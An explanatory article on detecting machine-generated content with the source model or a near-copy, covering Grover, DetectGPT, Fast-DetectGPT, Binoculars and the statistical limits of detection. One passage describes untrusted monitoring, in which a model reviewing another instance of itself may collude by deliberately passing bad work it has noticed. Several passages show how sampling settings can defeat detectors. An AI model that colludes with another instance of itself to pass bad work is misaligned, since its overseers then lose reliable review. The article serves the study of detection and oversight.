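# When the best detector of a model's output is a copy of the model

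## What does it mean for a copy of a model to detect its output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material after training on very many examples. A detector is a system that scores such material, usually for whether a machine made it. In several experiments, the best detector of a model's output was the model itself or a closely related model.

An early example is Grover, a language model that writes a news article from a headline and a few other details, introduced in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). Of the detectors tested, a version of Grover was best at telling Grover's articles from human journalism, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. For images, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator's own image-compression component to trace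 pictures to that generator. In AI oversight, one instance of a model may review the work of another, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that already review their own proposed code changes.

The generator is the model that produced the item being examined (some papers say "source model"). A copy is a separate instance with the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A model from the same line that differs in size, version or checkpoint (a snapshot saved partway through training) is only a near-copy. The best detector of Grover's output was, strictly speaking, a near-copy, because Zellers and colleagues built the detector from the checkpoint at training step 700,000 and the generator from the one at step 800,000.

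### How a model produces text and images

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the probability of that token is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

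A model assigns nearly all the probability to one token after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many tokens after "The story begins with". Entropy measures this spread, and low entropy means a confident prediction.

Both examples come from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), which also illustrates how a model picks a token from its probabilities. A line of length one is divided into pieces, one for each token, and each piece is as long as its token is probable. A dart thrown at random hits one of the pieces, and the model adds that piece's token to the text. The model then recomputes the probabilities, and the process repeats for the next token. Because the throw is random, a model hardly ever writes its most probable text. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, the model picks it all seven times in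 only about one run in 270.

Operators usually adjust the model's token probabilities before sampling from them. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less so. "Top-p" sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to some total probability, typically 0.9 to 0.95, and discards the rest. These settings and the prompt, the instruction given to the model, belong to a particular run, so someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have them unless the operator shares them. Not having the prompt, in particular, can ruin a detector.

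What makes a copy useful for detection is that the same arithmetic works on a finished text, whoever wrote it. Feed the text in, and at each position the copy yields the probability it would have given to the token that actually follows. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.081. This product shrinks as a text gets longer, so researchers often report perplexity instead, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here it is about 2.3. A text has low perplexity when the model assigns its tokens high probabilities on average.

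Many image generators have no list of token probabilities to read. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX generate pictures in a compressed form, as *CrossFlow* (2026) explains. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small block of numbers and a decoder expands the block back into pixels. They then train another network to turn random noise into blocks of that kind. To make a new picture, the system refines noise step by step into a compressed picture and then decodes it. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) gives a compression ratio of 48 for SDXL and 12 for FLUX, so SDXL represents a picture 1,024 pixels square with about 65,000 numbers instead of 3.1 million. The decoder supplies the rest of the detail in every picture the system makes, so it can help to identify the source.

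### Measuring a detector

A white-box detector can run the generator and read its probabilities or internal components. A black-box detector has no such access, and the people using it often do not know which generator to suspect. Many black-box detectors use the probabilities of a different model, called a surrogate, in place of the generator's. The same method can work in either setting. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), for example, reports both white-box and black-box tests on text from 12 source models.

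*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines detection as a yes-or-no classification. In practice, most detectors compute a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more machine-made items but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of human-made items that the detector flags.

When machine text is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most of the flagged passages false alarms. Suppose an editor has 2,000 passages, of which 100 are machine-made, and a detector that catches 90% of machine text with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the machine-made passages and 95 of the 1,900 human ones, so more than half of the 185 flagged passages are human. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag only 19 human passages. If half the passages were machine-made, the original detector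 would flag 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, so only about 5% of the flagged passages would be human. Zellers and colleagues tested Grover on equal numbers of human and machine articles, which is a reasonable way to compare detectors but a poor guide to how well one would work where machine text is rare.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *WaveDetect* (2026) explains this as the chance that a randomly chosen positive item, here a machine-made text, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, here a human-written text. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A figure well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text.

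One weakness of the AUROC is that it covers every threshold, including those that would give an editor far too many false alarms. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) therefore also reports a partial AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates between 0 and 5%. Such a figure is useful because detectors can perform very badly when false alarms must be rare. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested fourteen configurations of existing detectors on short social-media posts about disasters. AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, and the best configuration caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts at a threshold meant to keep false alarms rare. At that rate, a detector would catch three or four of the editor's 100 machine-made passages.

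### Three ways to use a copy

"Using the model to detect its own output" can mean at least three procedures: reading numbers out of a copy of the model, training the copy to be a classifier, or asking it in words whether it wrote the text. Papers do not always distinguish these procedures, and self-recognition results from one carry over to another less often than the papers' titles suggest.

Reading means running the copy on the finished text and recording numbers it computes. These may be token probabilities or activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to those probabilities. The choice can determine whether detection works. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had several small open models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then tried to tell these summaries from human-written ones. With the original prompt available,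 perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B separated its own summaries from the human ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Without the prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than chance. For another model, Ministral-3-8B, it fell to 0.32, which means the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own. Yet a simple linear classifier on the activations still reached 0.99 or better for both models without the prompt. The comparison was somewhat unequal, since the classifier was trained on labelled summaries (four-fifths of the data) while perplexity needs no examples. Even so, the copy's activations clearly contained information for telling the summaries apart that perplexity alone did not capture.

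Training a copy as a detector changes its weights. Zellers and colleagues added a marker at the end of each article and fed the network's internal state at that point to a new output layer with two answers, human or machine. They then trained the whole network on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles. The result is a classifier that started from the generator's weights, or nearly the same ones, but is no longer strictly a copy. Training it requires labelled examples from the generator it is meant to detect.

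Asking a model whether it wrote a passage requires the least access, because anyone who can use a chatbot can do it without seeing probabilities or weights. The results have often been poor. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten large models this question about a set of texts, of which each model had written a tenth. Most models usually answered "no", and most scored below the 90% accuracy they would have reached by always answering "no". When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, their average accuracy was within one percentage point of the 10% expected by chance.

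This result and the 0.99 reported by Ardoin and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The two experiments used the model differently, and the task was to distinguish its text from human writing in one and from the output of nine other models in the other.

There is also more direct evidence that reading a model's probabilities and asking it questions measure different things. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that each of five chat models made more confident predictions (lower entropy) while processing its own replies than while processing those of the other four. Models could also report in words when someone had planted text in their replies, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. A similar problem had already come up in tests of language models' grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability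 measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguished measuring a model's probabilities directly from asking the model about a sentence. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, followed up with 21 open models and concluded that a model's answers give no privileged view of its own probabilities. A "no" from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what a white-box detector built on the same weights could find.

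### Who made it, and is anything wrong with it?

So far, the detector's task has been to judge whether this model made the item. It might instead have to judge whether the item is false, faulty or harmful. Zhou and Zhan give everyday reasons for separating these questions. People spread false rumours without a machine's help, a chatbot may repeat the authorities' warning accurately, and a disaster victim may use a chatbot to fix the grammar of a real call for help. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out that "real or fake" tests mix the questions because they count a machine's paraphrase of a true story as fake.

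Grover's detector is better at recognizing machine-written text than at recognizing false text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, had Grover's generator extend CNN articles with a one-sentence answer to a question about the story, and labelled each answer true or false by hand. They then trained the detector separately on two tasks. It distinguished Grover's answers from human ones with 83% accuracy, and Grover's true answers from its false ones with 71% accuracy. The second result was partly due to length, because the false answers tended to be longer, and accuracy dropped to 62% on short false answers. Another test reversed the meaning of two statements in a New York Times article by adding one "not" and deleting another. The detector's accuracy was 53%, close to guessing.

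The failure makes sense because a model samples false sentences from the same kind of distribution as true ones, in the same style. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means "typical, not correct". Whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the text. Schuster and colleagues also gave the true-or-false task to two human volunteers. The one who could use only the article did about as well as the detector, and the one who could look things up did much better.

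Most research on text and image detection is about identifying where an output came from. In oversight, the reviewer usually knows that already and has to judge whether, for example, the code contains a security hole or the email leaks a confidential document. The same measures apply, but a false alarm is now acceptable work that the reviewer flags, and the AUROC is the chance that a bad action scores as more suspicious than a good one. The results transfer less easily, because a copy that identifies its own code with near-perfect accuracy might still miss a bug in it, particularly if the bug arose from a gap in knowledge that the copy shares.

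Untrusted monitoring is the use of a capable but possibly misaligned model to review another model's work. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The two models are usually instances of the same AI, according to the entry *untrusted monitoring* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The reviewer can follow work too intricate for a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, but it may also collude by deliberately passing bad work it has noticed.

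## Why would a generator recognise its own output best?

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a statistical test between two distributions. $P_M(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces the text $x$, and $P_Q(x)$ is the probability that a human writer does. A copy of the generator can compute $P_M(x)$, but nobody can compute $P_Q(x)$, and it isn't even obvious whose writing it should describe. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), for instance, the human distribution may describe a single person or group.

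### The best possible test

If a detector did have both probabilities, a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 would settle what to do with them. The detector should compute the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

and flag the texts for which it is highest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more machine text.

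Flagging a text $x$ adds $P_M(x)$ to the share of machine text caught and $P_Q(x)$ to the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is limited, a detector should first flag the texts with the highest ratio $P_M(x)/P_Q(x)$, because they add the most detection per false alarm.

Suppose that only three texts are possible:

| Text | $P_M$ | $P_Q$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
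| c | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the ratio test flags b every time and catches 30% of machine text. Someone with only a copy of the generator would rank the texts by $P_M$, which puts a at the top. Flagging a every time would give a false-alarm rate of 50%, so to stay at 10% this detector can flag it only one time in five, which catches 12% of machine text. Flagging one text in ten at random would catch 10%.

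The generator writes *a* more often than anything else, but so do people. Real text is also full of stock phrases and standard openings that are likely no matter who is writing, and a copy of the generator gives them all high scores.

### What the copy leaves out

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, have a starker example. In an imaginary "Kingdom of Bit", people speak using only the words "yes" and "no". A wizard adds synthetic citizens who say "yes" with a fixed probability $q$, whatever came before. Suppose a detector scores each speaker by the average log-probability of their words under the wizard's model. The expected gap between synthetic and real citizens is

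$$\log\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)(q - \bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is how often real citizens say "yes". As $q$ approaches one half, the logarithm approaches zero and the gap disappears, however differently real people talk. At exactly one half, every ten-word message has the same probability under the wizard's model, 1 in 1,024. The score then carries no information at all, even if real citizens say "yes" nine times in ten. Anyone who had listened to real citizens for a few minutes would do better.

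Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any other value of $q$, a suitable rescaling of the log-probabilities recovers the difference. Their detector learns such a rescaling for real text from a collection of human passages. They tested it on five open generators, using each generator's own probabilities, against the best existing method that used the same probabilities without rescaling. The average AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.886 on Wikipedia passages and from 0.801 to 0.838 on news. The gains are modest, but they suggest that human text supplies information that a copy of the generator lacks, since both detectors used the generator's own probabilities.

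The copy can calculate what scores its own text should get, and for long passages these scores roughly follow a bell curve. Zhou and colleagues can therefore set a threshold that misses, for example, about 5% of machine text before looking at any human writing. The false-alarm rate, however, depends on $P_Q$, and estimating it takes human examples. This is the error rate that matters more to a teacher who is afraid of accusing an honest student.

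Even $P_M$ can't be computed from the weights alone, because it also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text from one small Llama model under 37 settings, then tested two leading detectors that used the same model and its chat-tuned version to score the text. The better detector, Binoculars, had an AUROC of 0.94 at a temperature of 0.9, but 0.02 at 1.1. A mild repetition penalty, which makes words already in the text slightly less likely, also reduced the AUROC to 0.07.

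Binoculars got the two kinds of text the wrong way round because it treats surprising text as human, and these settings make the generator's text more surprising than human writing. At a temperature of 1.3, the generated text had a perplexity of about 14,500 under the model, compared with 14 for human writing. It was mostly nonsense, and a detector with the correct ratio would have detected it easily. Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the model's predictions over all their settings, as someone might if they didn't know which setting the operator had used, but at a temperature of 1.1 this raised the AUROC only to 0.03.

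### Filling in the human half

Most practical detectors replace $P_Q$ with something they can compute. Koike and colleagues collected methods from text detection and from membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. They showed that many of these methods approximate the same likelihood ratio and differ mainly in what they use for the human term.

| Method | Designed for | Stand-in for the human probability |
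|---|---|---|
| Reference | Membership inference | Probability under another, usually smaller, language model |
| Zlib | Membership inference | How far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text |
| Binoculars | Text detection | How surprising one model finds another model's predictions for the same text |
| DetectGPT | Text detection | Average probability of reworded versions of the text |
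| Neighbourhood attack | Membership inference | The same as DetectGPT |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Text detection | Average probability of alternative tokens at each position |
| Min-K% | Membership inference | None (it averages the least likely tokens) |

The first three methods use an outside reference. For example, if a second language model has learned from human writing, its probabilities are an estimate of $P_Q$. Both models give a stock phrase a high probability, so the two probabilities cancel. But the reference is also a machine, and it may share many of the generator's tendencies.

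A badly chosen reference can also cancel the evidence. Machine text is more probable under the generator than human text is, but it also compresses better. These two differences offset each other in the Zlib score, so human and machine texts get similar scores. Koike and colleagues ranked Zlib tenth of 15 methods for membership inference, where all the texts are human, and fourteenth for detection.

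DetectGPT and similar methods use no separate estimate of human writing. DetectGPT blanks out parts of the text, has another model fill the gaps, and compares the original's probability under the generator with the average for the altered versions. That average roughly measures how likely the content is, regardless of its wording. If the generator wrote the passage, the original wording is probably unusually likely under the generator, and most changes make the text less probable. Changes to human writing have less effect because the author didn't choose words to suit the generator.

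This is at best a loose estimate of $P_Q$, because every probability in it comes from the generator. It works only if exact wording affects the generator's probabilities more than the true human ones, an assumption that Koike and colleagues acknowledge.

A more direct approach is to compare the text with a sample of human writing. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes a detector with two reference samples, one human and one machine-made. It reduces each text to a sequence drawn from a few discrete states and measures which sample the new sequence resembles more. For these simplified sequences, its score is exactly a log-likelihood ratio. If nobody knows which generator to suspect, $P_M$ also needs a stand-in, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses a mixture of the distributions of many models.

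### Text the model wrote and text it has read

Membership inference appears in that table because, under ideal conditions, it has the same best test as text detection. Koike and colleagues prove this for a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Such a model gives each text a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so a text $x$ that occurs $k$ times among $N$ training texts has probability $P_M(x) = k/N$.

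Now compare two ways in which the training set might have come about. Either all $N$ texts are random draws from human writing, or one of them is certainly $x$ and the other $N-1$ are random draws. Finding $k$ occurrences of $x$ is more probable on the second account than on the first by a factor of

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}P_Q^{\,k-1}(1-P_Q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}P_Q^{\,k}(1-P_Q)^{N-k}} = \frac{k}{N P_Q} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

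where $P_Q$ is short for $P_Q(x)$. If a text has a one-in-a-million chance of being any given human text, and it turns up three times in a training set of a million, the ratio is 3.

Real language models mostly see their training data once and don't memorise it perfectly, so they don't reach the limit that the proof describes. Still, across the 15 methods, those that did well at one task tended to do well at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Binoculars, designed to detect machine text, had the best average on both. Koike and colleagues note that methods won't necessarily rank the same on two tasks just because the tasks share an optimal test.

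This connection is mostly a warning for detection, because a high probability under a copy may mean either that the model generated the text or that the text was in its training data. Koike and colleagues mention earlier work by Naseh and Mireshghallah, who found that membership tests often mistake new machine-generated text for training data. A detector could make the opposite mistake and flag a human author's work because the model had memorised it. A good estimate of $P_Q$ would prevent some of these errors, since people also reproduce famous passages, but a private essay that happened to be in the training data would still look machine-generated.

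### When the two sources are too close

Suppose someone did have both probabilities, exactly. How well they could do would then depend on how far apart the two distributions are. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_M(x) - P_Q(x)|$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a standard result, Le Cam's lemma, to show that for any detector the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$.

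For the three texts above, the distance is 0.3, so the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. Flagging both a and b reaches this limit, with 60% false alarms and 10% misses. A detector that catches 90% of machine text with 1% false alarms needs a distance of at least 0.89, so the two sources can hardly overlap. A similar limit on the AUROC, from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, is

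$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. The formula gives an upper bound, which even the best test may not reach. For the three texts, the bound is about 0.76 and the ratio test reaches 0.70.

Koike and colleagues state the limit in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q \| P_M)$, which is the average of $\log(P_Q/P_M)$ over human texts. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, the best detector's accuracy exceeds 50% by exactly $\mathrm{TV}/2$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds TV in terms of the divergence, then gives

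$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2} \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q \| P_M)}{8}}$$

With a divergence of 0.02, the advantage is at most 0.05, so no detector could be right more than 55% of the time.

Training a language model to predict human text reduces the divergence between its output and human writing. The better the training works, the less there is for any detector to find, including a copy of the model. If the model imitated human writing perfectly, even an exact copy would do no better than guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* presents evidence of this trend among GPT-2 models, with larger ones producing text at a smaller estimated distance from human writing, though it notes that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate.

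The standard for a perfect imitator is very high because small errors in the model's predictions add up as a text gets longer. A total divergence of 0.02 over a 100-token passage is an average of only 0.0002 per token.

They also add up over several texts from one source, as Chakraborty and colleagues argue in reply to claims that detection is impossible. Their example is a social media account run by either a person or a bot. If the posts are independent, the distance between the two possible collections grows towards 1 with every post, and the number of posts needed grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$. In the three-text example, multiplying the ratios for 30 texts from the same source would bring each error rate down to about 1 or 2%. This doesn't help with a single short essay, and posts by one person on one subject are hardly independent.

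### The tail that sampling cuts off

Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, leaves a trace that could be very strong. Imagine a model that predicts human writing perfectly. If it sampled from its full distribution, no detector could tell its text from a person's. Now let it discard the least likely 4% at every step. Each token of machine text must come from the remaining 96%, whereas a human writer uses a discarded token 4% of the time. The probability that a human text of 100 tokens contains none of them is

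$$0.96^{100} \approx 0.017$$

A detector could flag every text that contains no discarded token. It would catch all the machine text, with a false-alarm rate of 13% for texts of 50 tokens, about 1.7% for 100 tokens and 0.03% for 200. Truncation raises the total variation distance for 100-token texts from zero to 0.983. The Kullback–Leibler bound is no longer useful, because the divergence becomes infinite once a person might write some text that the generator can't produce.

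Zellers and colleagues used this argument to explain why Grover was so good at detecting its own articles. It also avoids the copy's main handicap, because the detector can rule the generator out without a model of human writing. If a text contains a token that the generator could not have produced, $P_M(x)$ is zero and so is the ratio, whatever the value of $P_Q(x)$. But the detector must identify which tokens the generator would have discarded at each position, and these depend on how the generator ranks the vocabulary in that exact context.

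Even a near-copy of the generator would keep a somewhat different set of tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, compared the tokens that models of different sizes from the same family would keep. When each GPT-2 model kept its ten most likely tokens, two models had about seven in common on average. With top-p sampling at 0.95, fewer than half of the tokens kept by either model were kept by both. The models probably disagree mostly about unlikely tokens near the cutoff, which the generator seldom picks, so a near-copy may lose less accuracy than these figures suggest. But over a few hundred tokens, it would sometimes treat a token that the generator had chosen as impossible.

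The direct evidence that Grover's detector used the tail is weaker. Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest when the generator kept between 94% and 98% of the probability. Below that range, the missing tail presumably made the text easier to detect. Above it, Grover's articles drifted further from human writing as they went on, because the model had trained only on human text and never on its own. The setting that best evaded BERT, a model that reads text in both directions at once, discarded considerably more of the tail than the one that best evaded a Grover detector of the same size. We would expect this if BERT had trouble identifying where the tail began. The result fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which features the trained detector used.

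The 1.7% figure depends on several idealisations. One is that people use discarded tokens as often as the model predicts, which is nearly true on average. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over human fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. With top-p set to 0.95, the models would have discarded 3.9% of the human writers' tokens in one analysis and 4.7% in another.

But the 4% rate is an average, and it can vary between passages. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that rates for single tokens cannot establish what happens to whole passages. Suppose that half of all human passages are formulaic and use a discarded token only 1% of the time, while the other half do so 7% of the time. The average is still 4%, but about 18% of 100-token passages would contain no discarded token. The false-alarm rate would be more than ten times the ideal figure, and nearly all the people wrongly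 flagged would be those who write in a plain, predictable way.

The calculation also assumes that the detector has the prompt and the sampling settings, and that nobody has edited the text. Under the strict rule, one unusual word added by a human editor would be enough to classify a machine-written essay as human, so a practical detector would have to count unlikely tokens and allow a few. If the operator did not truncate the sampling distribution, the detector cannot rely on the absence of unlikely tokens, because the model could have sampled them.

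Truncation also leaves cruder traces that an outsider can detect without knowing where the tail lies. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only two measurements, the variety of a text's phrasing and its average log-probability under an unrelated model. The average AUROC was 0.935 for text sampled with top-p at 0.95. Sampling rules that discard fewer of the tokens people use made Qwen2-7B harder to detect, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.16, but the results for GPT2-XL were mixed. The traces also depend on the kind of truncation. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), a detector trained on text sampled from a fixed number of top tokens scored 90% on more text of that kind but 44% on text sampled without truncation. A copy that can work out the exact tail should do better than such detectors, but the advantage may be small when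 texts are long and truncation is heavy.

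## How much does having the source model help in detecting its text?

The claim that a generator is its own best detector goes back to Grover. The usual evidence is that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for other detectors, but the detectors differed in size. The 92% is for the largest Grover detector, with 1.5 billion parameters, on articles from a generator of the same size. None of the alternatives that Zellers and colleagues tested had more than 355 million parameters, and larger detectors generally did better, whether or not they were related to the generator.

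The table gives accuracies for detectors of similar size (the BERT models are slightly smaller than the others).

| Generator | Detectors | Grover | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | about 355 million | 79.5% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| 355 million | about 355 million | 91.0% | 78.9% | 77.2% |
| 124 million | about 124 million | 90.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% |

Grover's lead over the best alternative is now 8 to 12 percentage points, which is still large. But a detector's size can matter more than being from the same model family as the generator. The larger BERT detected the smallest generator's articles with 93.7% accuracy, better than the Grover detector that was the same size as the generator.

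Zellers and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which the detector had to pick out the machine-written article from a pair with the same headline, one by a human and one by a machine. Among the 355-million-parameter models, Grover was 98.4% accurate and BERT 90.4%. Among the smallest models, Grover's lead almost disappeared, at 97.0% to 96.6%.

Starting a detector from Grover's weights was not enough by itself to detect Grover's text. When Zellers and colleagues replaced the usual 5,000 machine-written training articles with 16 to 256 from the largest generator, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to about 78%.

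### Was it the weights or the news?

Grover was trained only on news, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages. GPT-2's perplexity on news articles was more than 5 points higher than that of a Grover model of the same size. Training on a lot of news helps a detector recognize human-written articles, regardless of which model generated the fake ones. So Grover may have done well as a detector because of its training data rather than because it shared the generator's weights.

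BERT got some extra training on the same news collection, but on only about 3% as many passages as the largest Grover processed. Zellers and colleagues don't describe any such training for GPT-2.

Grover's developers explain that a detector needs an "inductive bias" similar to the generator's, meaning the tendencies, built in by a model's design and training, that shape what it learns from examples. BERT reads in both directions and does better than left-to-right models on standard language tests, so its poor results against Grover's articles suggested that general ability was not what mattered.

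GPT-2's result is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, at least if the bias comes from the architecture. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover and also processes text from left to right, yet on the 355-million-parameter generator's articles it scored 14 points below Grover and slightly below BERT. Grover's advantage over GPT-2 must therefore have come from training.

Another result suggests that Grover's skill at detection was not specific to its own writing. A Grover detector trained on Grover's articles recognised news by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, although GPT-2's news may have been easier to detect because it was worse. Zellers and colleagues did not try a better test, which would use a second Grover trained on the same news from a different random starting point. If the second Grover detected the first one's articles just as well as the first did, that would indicate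 that Grover detected them well because of the news it was trained on, rather than because it was the same model.

### Detectors that need no training

The detectors that followed Grover mostly read a model's probabilities and need no labelled examples. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, test whether rewording a passage makes it less probable, as it usually does when the model wrote it. Their method has four steps:

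1. Have T5, a model that fills gaps in text, replace random two-word stretches of the passage until about 15% of its words have been through this treatment. Do this 100 times, starting from the original each time.
2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of each altered version under the suspected generator.
3. Subtract the average for the altered versions from the original's log-probability, and divide by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities.
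4. Flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

In symbols, with $\tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_k$ as the altered versions, the score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log P_M(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}, \qquad \tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_M(\tilde{x}_j)$$

where $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −500 and its altered versions average −520, with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 2.5, and the passage is probably the model's. If another passage has −560 and its altered versions average −558, the score is −0.25, which is more typical of a person.

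The source model is needed only for the second step, but the method depends on that step. Mitchell and colleagues compare the effect to an accidental watermark. A model gives some phrasings higher probability than others that a person would find just as good, and this pattern identifies the model. The pattern differs somewhat between models. When they scored text from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J with each of the three models, each model's text was easiest to detect using its own probabilities.

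DetectGPT is slow because the generator has to process a hundred versions of every passage. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare single tokens instead. One pass over the text supplies the probabilities of all the alternatives. One model, $p_1$, proposes alternative tokens and another, $p_2$, scores them. The expected score of the alternatives at position $i$ is

$$\tilde{\mu}_i = \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<i})$$

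where $x_{<i}$ is the text before that position. The detector adds up the differences between the actual tokens and these expectations:

$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_i \left[\log p_2(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \tilde{\mu}_i\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde{\sigma}_i^2}}$$

Here $\tilde{\sigma}_i^2$ is the variance of the alternatives' scores. Someone with the source model can use it in both roles.

Suppose it does play both roles, and at some position it gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log-probability is about −0.8. The difference is about +0.4 if the text continues with the most likely token and −1.5 if it continues with the least likely. A token drawn at random from these probabilities would contribute zero on average. A high total therefore means the writer kept choosing tokens that were more likely than a random draw would produce, as a model does when it samples at a low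 temperature or from a truncated distribution. In tests by Bao and colleagues, machine text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. Scoring a set of news articles took 4 minutes, compared with 22 hours for DetectGPT.

Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a ratio:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_2(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

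The numerator is the average surprise of the text's $L$ tokens under $p_2$, which is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. The denominator, called the cross-entropy, is the average surprise under $p_2$ of tokens drawn from $p_1$'s predictions at the same positions. It is a baseline for how surprising a text on this subject should be. If the baseline is 3.0, a text with an average surprise of 2.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and looks machine-made, while one with 3.3 has a ratio of 1.1 and looks human.

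Binoculars normally uses two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, a base model trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. Someone with an instruction-following source model can use it as $p_2$ and its base version as $p_1$. Fast-DetectGPT is closely related to Binoculars, since the numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT formula is the baseline minus the surprise, multiplied by the length of the text.

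Having the source model improved detection on the models of the time, but how much depended on the surrogate it was compared with. Bao and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.989 for Fast-DetectGPT with the source model and 0.968 with a fixed pair of surrogates. One of the surrogates, GPT-Neo, was also one of the five generators. Without its text, the averages are 0.987 and 0.960. On the same four remaining generators, the older DetectGPT averaged 0.949 with the source model and 0.847 with GPT-Neo.

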